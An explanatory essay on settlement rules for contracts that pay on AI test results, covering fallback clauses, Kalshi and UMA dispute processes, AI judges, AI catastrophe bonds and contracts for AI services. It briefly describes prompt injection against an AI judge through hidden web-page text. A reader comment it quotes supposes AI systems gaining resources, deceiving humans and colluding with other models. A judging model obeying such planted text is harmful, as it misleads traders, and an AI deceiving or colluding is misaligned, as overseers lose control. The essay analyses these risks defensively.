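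The No holder still has a good objection to the percentage reading. Someone who suspected in March that many problems were faulty had good reason to bet that no model would solve 45 of them. Correcting the faults made 90% easier to reach, so under the percentage reading the No holder loses the benefit of having predicted them correctly.

A refund avoids choosing between the readings, but it works only while the original parties still hold their contracts. Suppose the Yes holder bought at 30 cents and sold at 60 cents in July. The buyer would be owed 60 cents and the No holder 70, a total of $1.30 for a contract backed by only $1. Someone would have to recover the seller's 30-cent profit or make up the difference.

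A fair price avoids that problem because the two payments always add up to a dollar. But the payments depend on which day's price is used. The price on 10 May reflects what traders thought before Epoch announced its review. By 11 June they knew a correction was coming and were already guessing how it would affect the contract. The earlier price is fairer because it measures the value of the bet the parties made.

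Later in September, Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). That doesn't help the Yes holder under the literal reading, because there are still only 43 problems.

### A sequence of fallback clauses

The Marlin contract could avoid most of these disputes with six clauses. The fictitious Heron Laboratory has agreed to act as a second evaluator.

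> The exchange applies the first clause that fits, and stops trading as soon as it learns of an event in clauses 3 to 6.
>
> 1. **Outage.** If the results page is unavailable at the check time, the exchange uses the latest copy it saved in the previous 24 hours. If it has no such copy, it waits up to 14 days and uses the first score to appear from a run completed by the check time.
> 2. **Correction.** The exchange counts corrections that the Institute posts within seven days of the check time, and ignores later ones.
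> 3. **Changed test.** If the Institute changes the questions, scorer or harness, the exchange uses Marlin 2's score on the version named in this contract. If no such score exists, the 60% threshold applies to the new version, provided the scorer and harness are the same and at least 450 of the 500 original questions are unchanged. Otherwise clause 6 applies.
> 4. **Withdrawn model.** If Marlin Labs withdraws Marlin 2 before the Institute completes a run, clause 6 applies. A completed run still counts.
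> 5. **Closure.** If the Institute announces that it has permanently stopped publishing results, or its page is unavailable for more than 14 days after the check time, the exchange uses Heron Laboratory's score. Heron must use the questions, scorer and harness named in this contract and publish by 31 January 2028.
> 6. **Any other case.** Yes pays the average price, weighted by the number of contracts in each trade, over the seven days ending 24 hours before the first public notice of the problem. No pays the rest of the dollar. If fewer than 1,000 contracts changed hands in those seven days, the exchange calculates the average from the last 1,000 traded before that period ended.

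If the FrontierMath contract had included a version of clause 3 with the same 90% requirement, it would have gone to clause 6, because only 31 of the 50 problems (62%) remained unchanged. If Yes had traded at a steady 35 cents in the week before Epoch's notice, its holder would have received $350.

The 450-question limit is arbitrary, and clause 6 could misprice a contract that few people trade. Parties to a private bet with no market price would need a different final clause, perhaps a refund, which works well when the two original parties still hold the contract. A contract on which model ranks first would also need a rule for saturation.

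The final clause should still leave as little to choose as possible. Suppose the parties replace clause 6 with "In any other case, the exchange will use another credible source." The Institute then closes, Heron misses its deadline, and three respectable laboratories have scored Marlin 2 on Quarry at 58%, 59% and 61%. The exchange can pay No by choosing 58% or 59%, or Yes by choosing 61%. If a private contract let the No holder choose the source, the No holder could pick 58% and keep the whole stake, even though both sides might have thought the contract was an even bet.

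## Decide who declares the outcome and how disputes are heard

Even a contract that names every source in advance leaves some choices open. Suppose the Quarry Institute's page shows 60.2% for Marlin 2 at the check time, marked "provisional". Somebody has to decide whether a provisional score counts, and then release the money. The contract can give that job to the exchange, voters, a committee or a language model.

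### The exchange decides

Kalshi keeps the decision in house. Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, describes the steps:

1. Trading closes when the contract expires.
2. Kalshi's markets team checks the named source and applies the contract's rule.
3. If the answer is unclear, Kalshi can refer it to its Outcome Review Committee, a committee of the board whose decision is binding.
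4. Kalshi pays the winners, usually within a few hours.

A trader can send a "Request to Settle", but Kalshi doesn't have to act on it. Traders can't demand a review by the committee, and Shepstone found no formal arbitration or independent appeal.

This suits a contract on a leaderboard because a careful employee can read the top line in a minute and one company is accountable for the result. Kalshi also collects fees whichever side wins, so it usually has little reason to prefer Yes or No.

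Mistakes are the larger problem. In January 2026 Kalshi wrongly settled several markets on how many games American football teams would win. The San Francisco 49ers won 12, so a contract on more than 10.5 should have paid a dollar, but Kalshi at first refunded only what the buyers had spent. It paid them in full after a newsletter's coverage of the error drew more than a million views. Someone with a $40 claim on a little-known AI market can't count on that kind of publicity.

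An exchange can limit its own discretion by writing down what evidence it will accept. This protects traders best if they can read the terms before they buy, but the exchange may change them later. Kalshi's *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025), for example, amended some contracts the exchange had already certified.

### A bond, then a vote

Polymarket's US site also leaves outcomes to its staff. Its international site uses an oracle called UMA, which works in stages:

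1. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a $750 bond.
2. Others have two hours to challenge it. If nobody does, the proposal stands.
3. A first challenge cancels the proposal, and UMA asks for a new one.
4. A second challenge sends the question to people who hold UMA's token.
5. They vote over 48 to 96 hours. Each vote stays hidden until all are in, and its weight depends on how many tokens the voter has staked. Those who vote against the majority can lose some of their tokens.

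About 98.5% of Polymarket's markets settle without a vote. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 votes from before June 2026 and found that 54% ended in "too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. The rest ended in Yes (25%), No (19%) or "unknown" (2%). Most disputes therefore look like ordinary timing errors, which voters can correct without help from Polymarket's staff.

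The bond discourages frivolous challenges, but it also discourages small traders. A trader who would recover $300 by winning a dispute and lose $750 by losing it needs about a 71% chance of winning to break even (750/1,050).

Penalizing voters on the losing side also has a drawback. A voter who knows the true answer is No, but expects the majority to vote Yes, saves tokens by voting Yes. The system works if voters expect each other to vote truthfully.

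A few holders have much of the influence. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* relays a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, which found that nine digital wallets controlled nearly half the voting power in Polymarket disputes. In more than 300 disputes over a year, a voter held a position in the market under dispute. (Gensyn is developing a rival oracle.)

Shepstone estimates that 51% of UMA's tokens would cost about $22 million, while traders had about $330 million on Polymarket. The comparison overstates the danger because an attacker can win only the money in markets that go to a vote, and because buying that many tokens would push up their price. But it understates the danger from an attacker who already owns tokens and so needs to buy fewer.

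### The mineral deal and the suit

Polymarket's March 2025 market on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States settled as Yes although the two countries had not agreed to one. According to Shepstone, one holder cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, about 25% of the vote. That is not a majority, so other voters must also have chosen Yes.

Cryptonewz (2025) reports that UMA's supporters denied this was an attack. Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* includes a fuller defence from Tenadome, a pseudonymous Polymarket user. He argued that the large holders who decided the market always vote in disputes, are mostly connected with UMA's team and don't trade on Polymarket. He said they ignored a clarification from Polymarket because they wanted their rewards and feared losing tokens.

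If Tenadome is right, nobody manipulated the outcome by voting Yes to win a bet. The voting system would still be at fault, because its penalty for disagreeing with the majority would have led voters to approve an answer that public evidence contradicted. According to a second Cryptonewz (2025) report, Polymarket acknowledged that the market had settled too soon but denied a "market failure" and refused refunds.

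The other well-known dispute was over a Polymarket contract that asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in what the BBC and other outlets called a suit. Someone proposed Yes as the outcome, but UMA's voters settled the market as No. Estimates of the trading volume range from Shepstone's $14 million to Gensyn's $240 million.

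According to Gensyn, the voters argued that an earlier decision had found that a similar outfit wasn't a suit. Following precedent is a reasonable way to decide an unclear case, and it makes later decisions easier to predict. But a buyer who read only the contract wouldn't have known about the precedent.

These two failures need different remedies. Voters got the mineral market wrong even though it had a correct answer. The suit market needed a definition of "suit", and honest voters with no money at stake could still have disagreed about it. Most disputes about AI tests are probably of the second kind, over the meaning of a word such as "release" or "provisional".

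### How much stake should back a vote?

Liu and colleagues have a remedy for the first kind. They begin by comparing existing designs according to who supplies an answer and who checks it:

| Who supplies the answer | Who checks it | Example | Range of questions | Operator's work | What happens to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A data feed | A program | Chainlink, a provider of automated feeds | Narrow | Little | Automatic handling |
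| The operator | The operator | Kalshi | Wide | Every market | The operator prevents it |
| Anyone, with a bond | The operator | Reality.eth | Wide | Some markets | The operator prevents it |
| Anyone, with a bond | Voters | UMA | Wide | Little | No remedy if the vote itself is false |
| Anyone, with a bond | Voters, then a reviewer | Their own design | Wide | Little | The reviewer takes the false voters' stake |

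The second and third rows apply only if the operator is honest. If an employee of the exchange secretly owns No contracts, the table overrates both.

In their design, voters on a disputed market first commit tokens as a stake. The vote goes ahead only if

W ≥ π/α

W is the total stake committed to that market, π is the most anyone could gain from a false outcome, and α is the share of the vote needed to control the result. An attacker then needs a stake of at least αW, which is no less than π. This is the same as the trader's profit condition, with the lost stake as the penalty.

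Suppose a false Yes on Marlin 2 would gain its backers up to $650,000, and controlling the vote takes 65% of the stake. To make the attack unprofitable, the total stake, including the attackers' own, must be at least $650,000/0.65, or $1 million. Attackers would then have to stake at least $650,000, and would lose all of it. If the total stake were only $600,000, control would cost $390,000 and the attackers could make up to $260,000.

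A voter may use the same tokens to back several markets. If the same $1 million backed two markets like this one, attackers with $650,000 could falsify both, gain $1.3 million and still lose only $650,000. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They divide each market's required stake among its voters in proportion to what they committed, and a voter's shares across all markets may not add up to more than the tokens that voter has. Under this condition, two such markets need $2 million in tokens to back them.

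After the vote, traders get their money at once, but the winning voters' stake stays locked. Anyone who thinks the result is false can post a bond and appeal to a reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, the payout still stands, but the voters who backed the false result lose their stake, and the traders they harmed receive compensation from it.

The proof that cheating can't pay rests on several assumptions:

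- The market has one correct answer, which voters can find from public evidence.
- Everyone who votes has checked the evidence and knows that answer.
- The estimate of π is high enough, and gains from several false outcomes don't exceed the sum of their estimates.
- Somebody appeals every manipulated result in time.
- The reviewer always takes the stake behind a false outcome.
- The software carries out the rules correctly.

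Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption excludes the suit market. The fifth matters most, because a reviewer who takes bribes would bring back the problem the stake was meant to solve, and the paper doesn't specify who the reviewer is. The gain is also hard to bound for an AI test, because some of it can come from outside the contract.

Voters also need a reason to take part. Each market has a fixed pool of money that voters share in proportion to their stake, and a voter joins if the share covers the cost of checking the answer. To see how large the pools would have to be, Liu and colleagues ran a simulation on 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets. They used the money riding on each market as π, UMA's recorded stakes, and a 65% threshold. (Gensyn describes UMA's threshold as 50%.) The costs of checking are assumptions:

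| Average cost per voter | What it represents | Reward that covers 99% of markets |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | A check with AI help | About $20 |
| $1 | Five minutes of a person's time | About $120 |
| $4 | Twenty minutes | About $480 |

One forfeited $750 bond would cover any of these. The figure for the most expensive case rose to about $4,000 per batch when Liu and colleagues grouped the markets into the batches in which UMA had voted on them and set rewards more cautiously.

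The rewards are low partly because one or a few large holders can often supply the whole stake. This saves money, but it leaves the decision with the same few people UMA's critics worry about, and the reviewer is the only check on them.

Liu and colleagues excluded 24 markets because UMA's voters didn't have enough tokens to back them. They estimate that in those markets, the possible gain from a false outcome was larger than the stake needed to control the vote. Although these markets make up less than 1% of the sample, they are the ones an attacker would choose.

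### A committee of market participants

Credit default swaps, which pay out when a company or country defaults on its debt, have used committees since 2009. ISDA, the derivatives trade body, set up a Determinations Committee for each region. A full committee has ten dealers and five investment firms as voting members. Most decisions need 80% of the votes. If the committee falls short, the question can go to three outside reviewers.

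During Greece's debt restructuring in 2012, the European committee decided on 1 March that no default event had happened yet. Greece then used a legal power to force losses on bondholders who had refused a deal, and on 9 March the committee decided that this was a default event. The committee could answer "not yet" and take up the question again, as UMA's voters should have done with the mineral deal.

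The members know the market well, but they also trade in it. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* notes that critics accuse the committees of secrecy, conflicts of interest and inconsistent decisions. Requiring every firm with a stake in the outcome to step aside might leave a committee with hardly any members, because most large dealers hold these swaps. The 80% requirement partly substitutes for such a rule, since no single firm can pass a decision on its own.

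A contract on Marlin 2 doesn't have this difficulty. Plenty of people who can read an evaluation report have no money on the result, so the parties can insist on members with no stake.

### A language model fixed in advance

Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist, argues for an AI judge in the a16z crypto essay. The essay appears in the newsletter of a venture-capital firm that invests in blockchain companies, and Hall works with the firm's research lab. He proposes that whoever creates a contract choose an exact model version, an exact prompt and the information the model may use, and record all three on a blockchain. Traders can inspect them before buying. When the contract expires, the model runs and its answer determines who gets paid.

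Such a judge owns no tokens and can't take a bribe, and nobody can change its instructions after trading starts. Hall accepts that it will make mistakes, but argues that traders can allow for them in the price if the judge is predictable.

The best available measurements come from *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). Kota gave three language models 1,189 Kalshi questions that had already settled, and each model got the same search results.

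| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Three models vote separately, weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Three models read each other's reasoning, then vote | 76.1% |

Three models with unrelated errors would have reached about 91% accuracy by majority vote. The actual models fell short because they tended to fail on the same questions, with correlations between their errors of 0.53 to 0.69. For example, all three answered No when asked whether the S&P 500 share index would pass a certain level. It had, but the search returned only old forecasts.

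Kota's own figures give little support to his claim that the discussion did poorly because confident models talked others out of correct answers. The models changed only 88 answers after reading each other's reasoning, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. A net loss of two answers can't explain a gap of seven percentage points, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

His more useful finding is that when all three models agreed and were confident, they were right 97.9% of the time. This covered 47% of the questions. When the models split, the majority was right only 58% of the time. An exchange could let the models settle the questions on which they confidently agree and send the rest to people.

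Reading a score from a named page should be easier than answering most of Kota's questions, though only ten of them concerned science and technology. But his models could answer only Yes or No, and an AI judge also needs to be able to answer "too early", which is the most common result of a UMA vote.

Gensyn would combine an AI judge with a vote. The model answers first, and token holders can overturn its answer only with a large majority. If the model is wrong a fraction ε of the time, Gensyn calculates that the best threshold is 1 − ε, or 95% for a model that errs 5% of the time. This protects correct answers well, but when the model is wrong, anyone with slightly more than 5% of the vote can block the correction. With Kota's error rate of 16.6%, the threshold would be about 83%, and blocking would take about 17% of the vote. The large holder in the mineral-deal vote had enough votes to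 block a correction at either threshold.

### Objections to AI judges

If the model judging the outcome searches the web, a trader could mislead it by planting a false story on a minor news site or hiding text on a page that tells the model to answer Yes. The exchange can prevent most of this by showing the model only the contract and a saved copy of the source's page. The model will still accept a false figure if someone has altered that page.

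An AI judge can give different verdicts on the same case even if the model stays fixed. In a forum discussion of *RFC*, a 2026 proposal for AI judges in blockchain contracts, a commenter who had used a fixed model to accept or reject deliveries reported that about 4% of its verdicts changed when he ran it again. These were the borderline cases that people argue about. He suggested running the judge several times and applying a default rule whenever the verdicts differ.

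The contract also needs a rule for combining scores from repeated runs. Another commenter described a hypothetical case in which a judge runs five times and reports confidence of 0.99, 0.99, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.69. The draft contract required at least 0.7 but didn't specify how to combine the five scores. Using the mean (0.81) would release the payment, while using the median (0.69) would refund it. The proposal has since stopped using confidence to decide the result.

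A further difficulty with contracts on AI rankings is that the judge may be a model made by one of the ranked companies. Suppose an OpenAI model has to decide whether OpenAI or Anthropic leads a leaderboard. It has little room for favouritism if the page shows scores of 1,500 and 1,492, but more if it has to decide whether a limited launch counts as a release. If the model runs on OpenAI's computers, OpenAI could also change it or retire it before the contract expires.

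The exchange could instead save a copy of an open-weight model whose maker has nothing listed in the contract. Such a model may be hard to find, since the companies that release good open-weight models usually appear on the leaderboards too. The exchange could also use models from three rival companies and accept only a unanimous answer. This deals with favouritism but not with errors the models share.

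For a contract as simple as "the highest number in this column", the parties may not need a language model, since a short program can read the column. A person should make the final decision in difficult cases, where there is a footnote or an unexpected label.

### A minimum procedure

Whoever decides, the contract needs five things in writing: a deadline, a standard of evidence, a rule on recusal (stepping aside because of a conflict of interest), published reasons and a point at which the result becomes final. For the Marlin contract they could read:

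> The exchange declares the outcome within two business days after the period for corrections, or any fallback period, ends. A holder may dispute it within the next three business days, and a panel of three then decides within ten business days. The exchange names the three members and two substitutes before trading opens. Nobody may serve if they or a member of their household holds the contract or a related one, or works for, invests in or takes money from Marlin Labs, a competitor or the Institute. The panel considers the contract, the saved copies of the results page, the Institute's records of the run and its written answers. It changes the declared outcome only if that outcome is more likely than not to be wrong under the contract's wording. If the panel can't tell whether the payout condition was met, the exchange's last fallback clause applies. The exchange and the panel each publish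 their decision, the evidence they used and how each member voted. The exchange pays when the time for disputes has passed or the panel has decided, and nobody can reopen the outcome after that.

The exchange should charge anyone who files a dispute a deposit proportional to the amount at stake, perhaps 5%, and return it if the dispute succeeds. A flat deposit of $750 would shut out most small holders.

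Token holders can't easily meet the third rule, because they vote from anonymous wallets and no one can check whether they own contracts. An exchange can meet it for its staff and its panel. Kalshi draws its committee from its own board, so an outside panel would be a real change for Kalshi.

Published reasons make later decisions easier to predict if traders can find the reasons. If the panel decides that a score marked "provisional" counts, the exchange should write that rule into its next contract, so that buyers don't have to search old decisions, as they would have had to in the suit market.

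Finality is the hardest of the five to accept because some errors will stand. But winners can't safely spend money that the exchange might reclaim months later, and some will have already withdrawn it. If proof of a bribe appears after the outcome is final, the losing side can still sue whoever paid it, or claim against a locked stake if the contract has one. Neither remedy requires the exchange to take money back from holders who did nothing wrong.

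## Settle bonds, insurance and service contracts when one party runs the model

An exchange can forbid Marlin Labs and its staff to trade contracts on Marlin 2, but a bond, insurance policy or service agreement can't exclude the developer, because the developer is buying the protection or selling the service. Marlin Labs also runs the system on which the payment depends. It decides who gets access, keeps the logs, and may be the only party that knows about a bad result.

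### How an AI catastrophe bond would pay

Investors in a catastrophe bond take on the risk of a rare disaster, usually a hurricane or an earthquake. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI developers. Insurers have no long record of AI losses from which to set a price, and one disaster could cost more than any single insurer's capital. A bond for Marlin Labs would work like this:

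1. Marlin Labs sets up a separate company, which sells the bond to investors for $100 million.
2. The company keeps that money in safe assets as collateral.
3. Marlin Labs pays the investors a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium.
4. If a defined catastrophe (the trigger) occurs, the company releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.
5. If nothing happens before the bond ends, the investors get their $100 million back.

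AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% of the collateral a year. It adds a reward for risk of four to six times that, so the coupon comes to 10% to 14%, or $10 million to $14 million a year for Marlin Labs. Ordinary catastrophe bonds have historically paid two to five times the expected loss. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, their $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral. The coupon and collateral estimates depend on the 2%, which is a guess about events that have never happened.

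Part of the coupon would also depend on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", a score for each developer's safety practices that draws on independent evaluations. The bond therefore contains a second contract on test results, which affects payments every year even if no catastrophe occurs. On a $100 million bond, each percentage point of the coupon is worth $1 million a year to Marlin Labs. This gives the developer a reason to improve its safety, but also to look safer to the people who compile the index.

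### Who would report the catastrophe?

| Trigger | Who reports it | Who can delay it | How anyone would show that AI caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages above a set sum | The court | Either side, by appealing | Evidence at trial, much of it from Marlin Labs' logs |
| A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to resources above a set amount | Whoever detects it, often Marlin Labs | Whoever holds the logs | Records that link the model's commands to the accounts or machines |
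| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | Whoever compiles the total | Companies that report their losses late | A rule for which losses count as AI losses |
| A technical failure moves the money into escrow, and a court later confirms liability | The detector, then the court | The holder of the logs, then either side in court | A technical report at first, a trial later |

A court is the most independent reporter in the table, but Marlin Labs can settle a lawsuit privately, which leaves no court award. The bond's terms must specify whether a settlement counts. If it does, Marlin Labs could settle generously with the investors' money. If it doesn't, Marlin Labs has to lose in court to collect, so its lawyers would be arguing against its own payout. Liability insurers deal with this by taking control of the defence, and investors would want a similar right.

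The industry-wide total avoids arguments about which company was at fault. AI Frontiers accepts that it weakens each developer's reason to be careful, since everyone shares the cost of one company's failure. The escrow version protects the money quickly but gets it to victims no sooner than a court would. If the bond lasts three years and the lawsuit takes five, the terms have to keep the collateral in place after the bond would normally end.

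A reader commenting on the article in the AI Frontiers newsletter called the trigger conditions "the hard part". If the trigger is an AI controlling more than $10 million, the money could sit in the account of a person who does whatever the AI asks. An AI could also trick a human into helping it, work with models from other developers, or help somebody obtain a biological weapon that the person then uses. Court awards and industry totals don't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to decide which damage AI caused. Another reader objected that the worst catastrophes would leave no courts or industry to measure the damage, and a third replied that insurance would hardly matter by then.

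The article suggests that developers try several kinds of trigger and let the market choose. Each developer could define its own trigger before selling the bond, and investors would charge more for a vague one. This would improve the wording but wouldn't necessarily protect anyone. Investors lose money only when the trigger fires, so they would charge least for a narrow one that almost never does. A regulator that required developers to hold such bonds, which AI Frontiers suggests as an option, would also have to set a minimum standard for triggers.

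Most of the reader's puzzles have workable answers if the parties don't try to prove what the AI intended. The bond could cover losses from any intrusion in which the developer's model issued the commands, whether or not a person had asked it to. It would then also cover crimes by customers, and investors would charge for that.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds, whose collateral could go to poor countries during an outbreak. The triggers used counts of cases and deaths from the World Health Organization, and an outside modelling firm checked those counts against the bonds' terms.

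For Ebola, the terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country. An outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 2018 and 2020 killed more than 2,000 people but only a few in neighbouring Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing, though a separate World Bank cash fund did send money. For COVID-19, the terms ruled out any payment in the first 12 weeks. In April 2020, after more than 100,000 people had died worldwide, the World Bank announced that the outbreak had met the conditions, and about $196 million from the bonds and related derivatives went to 64 countries.

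In both cases anyone could check the outcome against published figures, as a settlement rule should allow. The critics complained that the figures were a poor guide to when countries needed money. The World Health Organization also depended on governments to test people and report deaths, so a country that tested little could delay its own payment. An index of AI losses would have the same weakness if its compilers relied on developers' incident reports.

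### A safety test as the trigger

The parties could avoid arguments about causes by using a test result. The UK's AI Security Institute has a suitable test, a "range" in which a model tries to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated network. In April 2026 the Institute reported that one checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. In May it reported that a newer checkpoint had finished it in 6 of 10.

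Suppose a bond pays if "the model completes the range". The parties could have meant any of these:

| Wording | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes at least once in ten attempts | Pays | Pays |
| Finishes more than half of ten attempts | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Finishes often enough to show, at the 95% level, that its true success rate is above 50% | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |

The strictest wording requires 9 successes out of 10. A model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed at least 6 times in 38% of 10-attempt tests, so 6 out of 10 is weak evidence that its true rate is above 50%.

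An "at least once" rule suits a bond about danger, since a real attacker may need only one success. But the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. The contract therefore has to fix the number of attempts, or the tester can decide the outcome by running more.

A threshold of "more than half" separates the two checkpoints, but luck may explain part of the difference in their results. If both were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the newer one would get six or more of the nine about 18% of the time. The contract also has to say which checkpoint counts. Under this wording, a contract that names only "Claude Mythos Preview" would pay in May, but one that names the April checkpoint would not.

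A larger problem is that if Marlin Labs receives $100 million when its own model completes the range, it can earn the money by training the model to do so. The payout should go to someone else, such as a fund that helps hospitals and power companies improve their security. Alternatively, the trigger could raise the coupon Marlin Labs pays.

### When the test and the loss come apart

Completing a simulated attack isn't a loss, and a loss can occur without it. This basis risk has a price. Imagine 1,000 possible years for Marlin Labs, with invented numbers:

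| | Model completes the range | Model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Major AI loss | 12 years | 8 years |
| No major AI loss | 18 years | 962 years |

A bond that covered the losses perfectly would pay in 20 of the 1,000 years, so its expected loss would be 2%. Under AI Frontiers' formula, its coupon would be 10% to 14%. The bond on the range pays in 30 of the 1,000 years, so its coupon is 15% to 21%. On $100 million of cover, the bond on the range costs $5 million to $7 million more each year, yet it pays nothing in 8 of the 20 years with a major loss.

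The parties could require both a completed range and a major loss. The bond would then pay in only 12 years, and the coupon would fall to between 6% and 8.4%. It would no longer pay out in years without a major loss, but it would still miss the same 8 years. To cover those years, the parties would need a trigger that follows the losses more closely, and they would again have to decide which losses AI caused.

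### Thresholds that a developer declares about itself

Several developers publish safety policies with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and judge for themselves whether their models have crossed those thresholds. A developer's announcement that its model has crossed one is a poor trigger for a contract, because the developer controls both the result and the date of the announcement. Its advantages are that it is quick and draws on tests that outsiders can't run.

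A declaration can also be ambiguous. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having concluded that the model had crossed the threshold that requires them. A contract that paid out when Anthropic applied the protections would have settled as Yes, but one that paid out when the model crossed the threshold would have had no clear answer.

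The developer's bias depends on whether a declaration brings it money or costs it money. Marlin Labs has reason to be cautious in public and declare early if a declaration releases money to it, but to order another round of tests if a declaration raises the coupon it pays. A contract that penalises caution could therefore weaken a safety policy. When no outside test exists, the parties could have the declaration trigger an independent review, which would decide the payment.

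### When to inspect work that an AI has done

In a service contract, the provider's usual temptation is to save money by secretly serving a cheaper model than the customer pays for. Tying payment to measured quality reduces this temptation, but careful measurement also costs money.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts in which the customer makes a cheap first inspection and then decides whether to pay for a full one. In one example, a good model costs the provider $1 to run and gives an answer worth $2, while a free model gives a worthless answer. If the first inspection reveals nothing and the full one costs $1, the customer pays $1 for the inspection and $1 for the answer, which leaves no net gain.

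They tested the idea on 805 prompts, with three OpenAI models as the provider's options. The first look checked only whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. The inspection compared the answer with one from a GPT-4 reference model. The best contract paid as follows:

| Answer | Inspect? | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Long | No | $0.03 |
| Short, and better than the reference | Yes | $0.47 |
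| Short, and not better | Yes | Nothing |

Under this contract, the provider earns most by using GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models. The customer gains an average of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than with the best contract that doesn't adapt. Answer length helps because GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, tends to write longer answers. The gain depends on the assumption that each answer that beats the reference is worth $2. In the calculation, the provider can choose only which model to use, but a real provider could also tell the cheaper model to keep its answers short.

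Saig and colleagues then used coding tasks, with a small set of tests first and a larger set if needed. The best sizes for their data were 3 tests and then 17 more. When tests are cheap, the customer should run the larger set after a perfect first result. When tests cost more, it should run the larger set only after a complete failure, and when they cost more still, it shouldn't inspect at all. A good model rarely fails every test, which is probably why running the larger set only after a complete failure is cheaper.

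Saig and colleagues show that contracts with random inspections need one sensible limit, which is that an inspection may reduce the payment but never raise it. Without this limit, a customer could pay only when an inspection finds a good answer, and save on inspections by promising larger payments less often. It could promise $10 and inspect one answer in ten, or promise $1,000 and inspect one in a thousand. A provider that always gives good answers expects $1 an answer either way, but the second plan costs the customer a hundredth as much in inspections. The customer could keep going until the payments were huge and almost never arrived.

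Their model also takes the evaluation as given. In practice, a customer who judges the answers saves 47 cents by deciding that a good one wasn't better, so the contract should use a fixed set of tests or an outside marker instead.

### How evidence against a provider builds up

Customers can usually cancel an AI service at any time, so a payment rule that works for a fixed period can fail. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) uses results from a 50-task coding test on which Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%. Opus cost 3.36 times as much to run as Sonnet.

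If a customer pays for each success but leaves after the first, the provider receives one payment whichever model it uses. Opus needs 1.6 attempts on average and Sonnet needs 2, but each Opus attempt costs so much more that Sonnet is the better choice for the provider. A higher payment per success doesn't change this. Paying only for an unbroken run of successes also fails if the customer leaves after the first failure, because the provider never gets paid.

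The solution keeps a running ratio that measures how much better the results fit the cheap model than the promised one. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.50/0.61, or about 0.82, and each failure by 0.50/0.39, or about 1.28. When the customer leaves, the provider receives a fixed sum B if the ratio is at or below a cutoff, and nothing otherwise. The cheapest contract that works no matter when or why the customer leaves uses a cutoff of 1.

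With ten tasks and a cutoff of 1, the provider needs six successes. An honest provider running Opus reaches six 66% of the time, and a cheat running Sonnet does so 38% of the time. If Opus costs $1 more per task, the cheat saves $10, so B must be at least $10/(0.66 − 0.38), or about $36.

An honest provider does even worse if the customer chooses when to leave. The ratio goes above 1 as soon as either of the first two tasks fails. This happens 63% of the time, and a customer who leaves at that point owes nothing.

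A higher cutoff protects the provider. If the cutoff is 1/α, an honest provider loses its payment with probability at most α, however the customer decides when to leave. A cutoff of 20 gives α = 5%. With a cutoff of 1, α is 100%, which promises the provider nothing. But a higher cutoff also makes cheating harder to catch. These figures follow from the same success rates, for a customer who always stays for a fixed number of tasks:

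| Tasks | Cutoff | Honest provider loses payment | Smallest B that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 34% | $36 |
| 100 | 1 | 13% | $136 |
| 13 | 20 | Almost never | About $111,000 |
| 200 | 20 | Under 1% | $273 |

With 13 tasks, the ratio can rise above 20 only after 13 failures. A cheat would almost never fail all 13, so only an enormous payment at stake would deter it. With fewer than 13 tasks, no payment would be large enough. Because the two models are so similar, a cheat's ratio would take about 120 tasks on average to climb from 1 to 20.

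A service contract with models this close should therefore have a minimum term of a few hundred tasks, or count a whole month's work as one step, before the customer can leave without paying. If the customer can leave after a single task, no cutoff above 1.28 can work, because one failure raises the ratio only to 1.28.

The customer may not know either model's success rate, so Velasevic and colleagues offer a version that needs only the promised rate, here 61%. The evidence again starts at 1, and the customer picks a stake, say 0.5. Each failure multiplies the evidence by 1 + 0.5 × 0.61, or 1.305, and each success multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.39, or 0.805. A provider that keeps its promise has the same protection against a false alarm. A badly chosen stake raises the payment needed to deter cheating.

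### What an insurer has to assume about lies

Insurance gives customers another way to cheat, because the price depends on what they say about their own systems. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) considers an insurer that charges a company for each risky action its AI agent takes, and charges more if the agent runs on an unreliable model.

In one example, an agent issues $1,000 in refunds. The charge is $500 for a reliable model and $700 for an unreliable one, so a company that lies about its model saves $200. If the insurer catches the lie 30% of the time, the penalty has to be at least $200/0.3, or about $667. Chen proves that, in general, the smallest penalty that removes the incentive to lie is the gain from lying divided by the chance of detection, for whichever lie makes that ratio largest.

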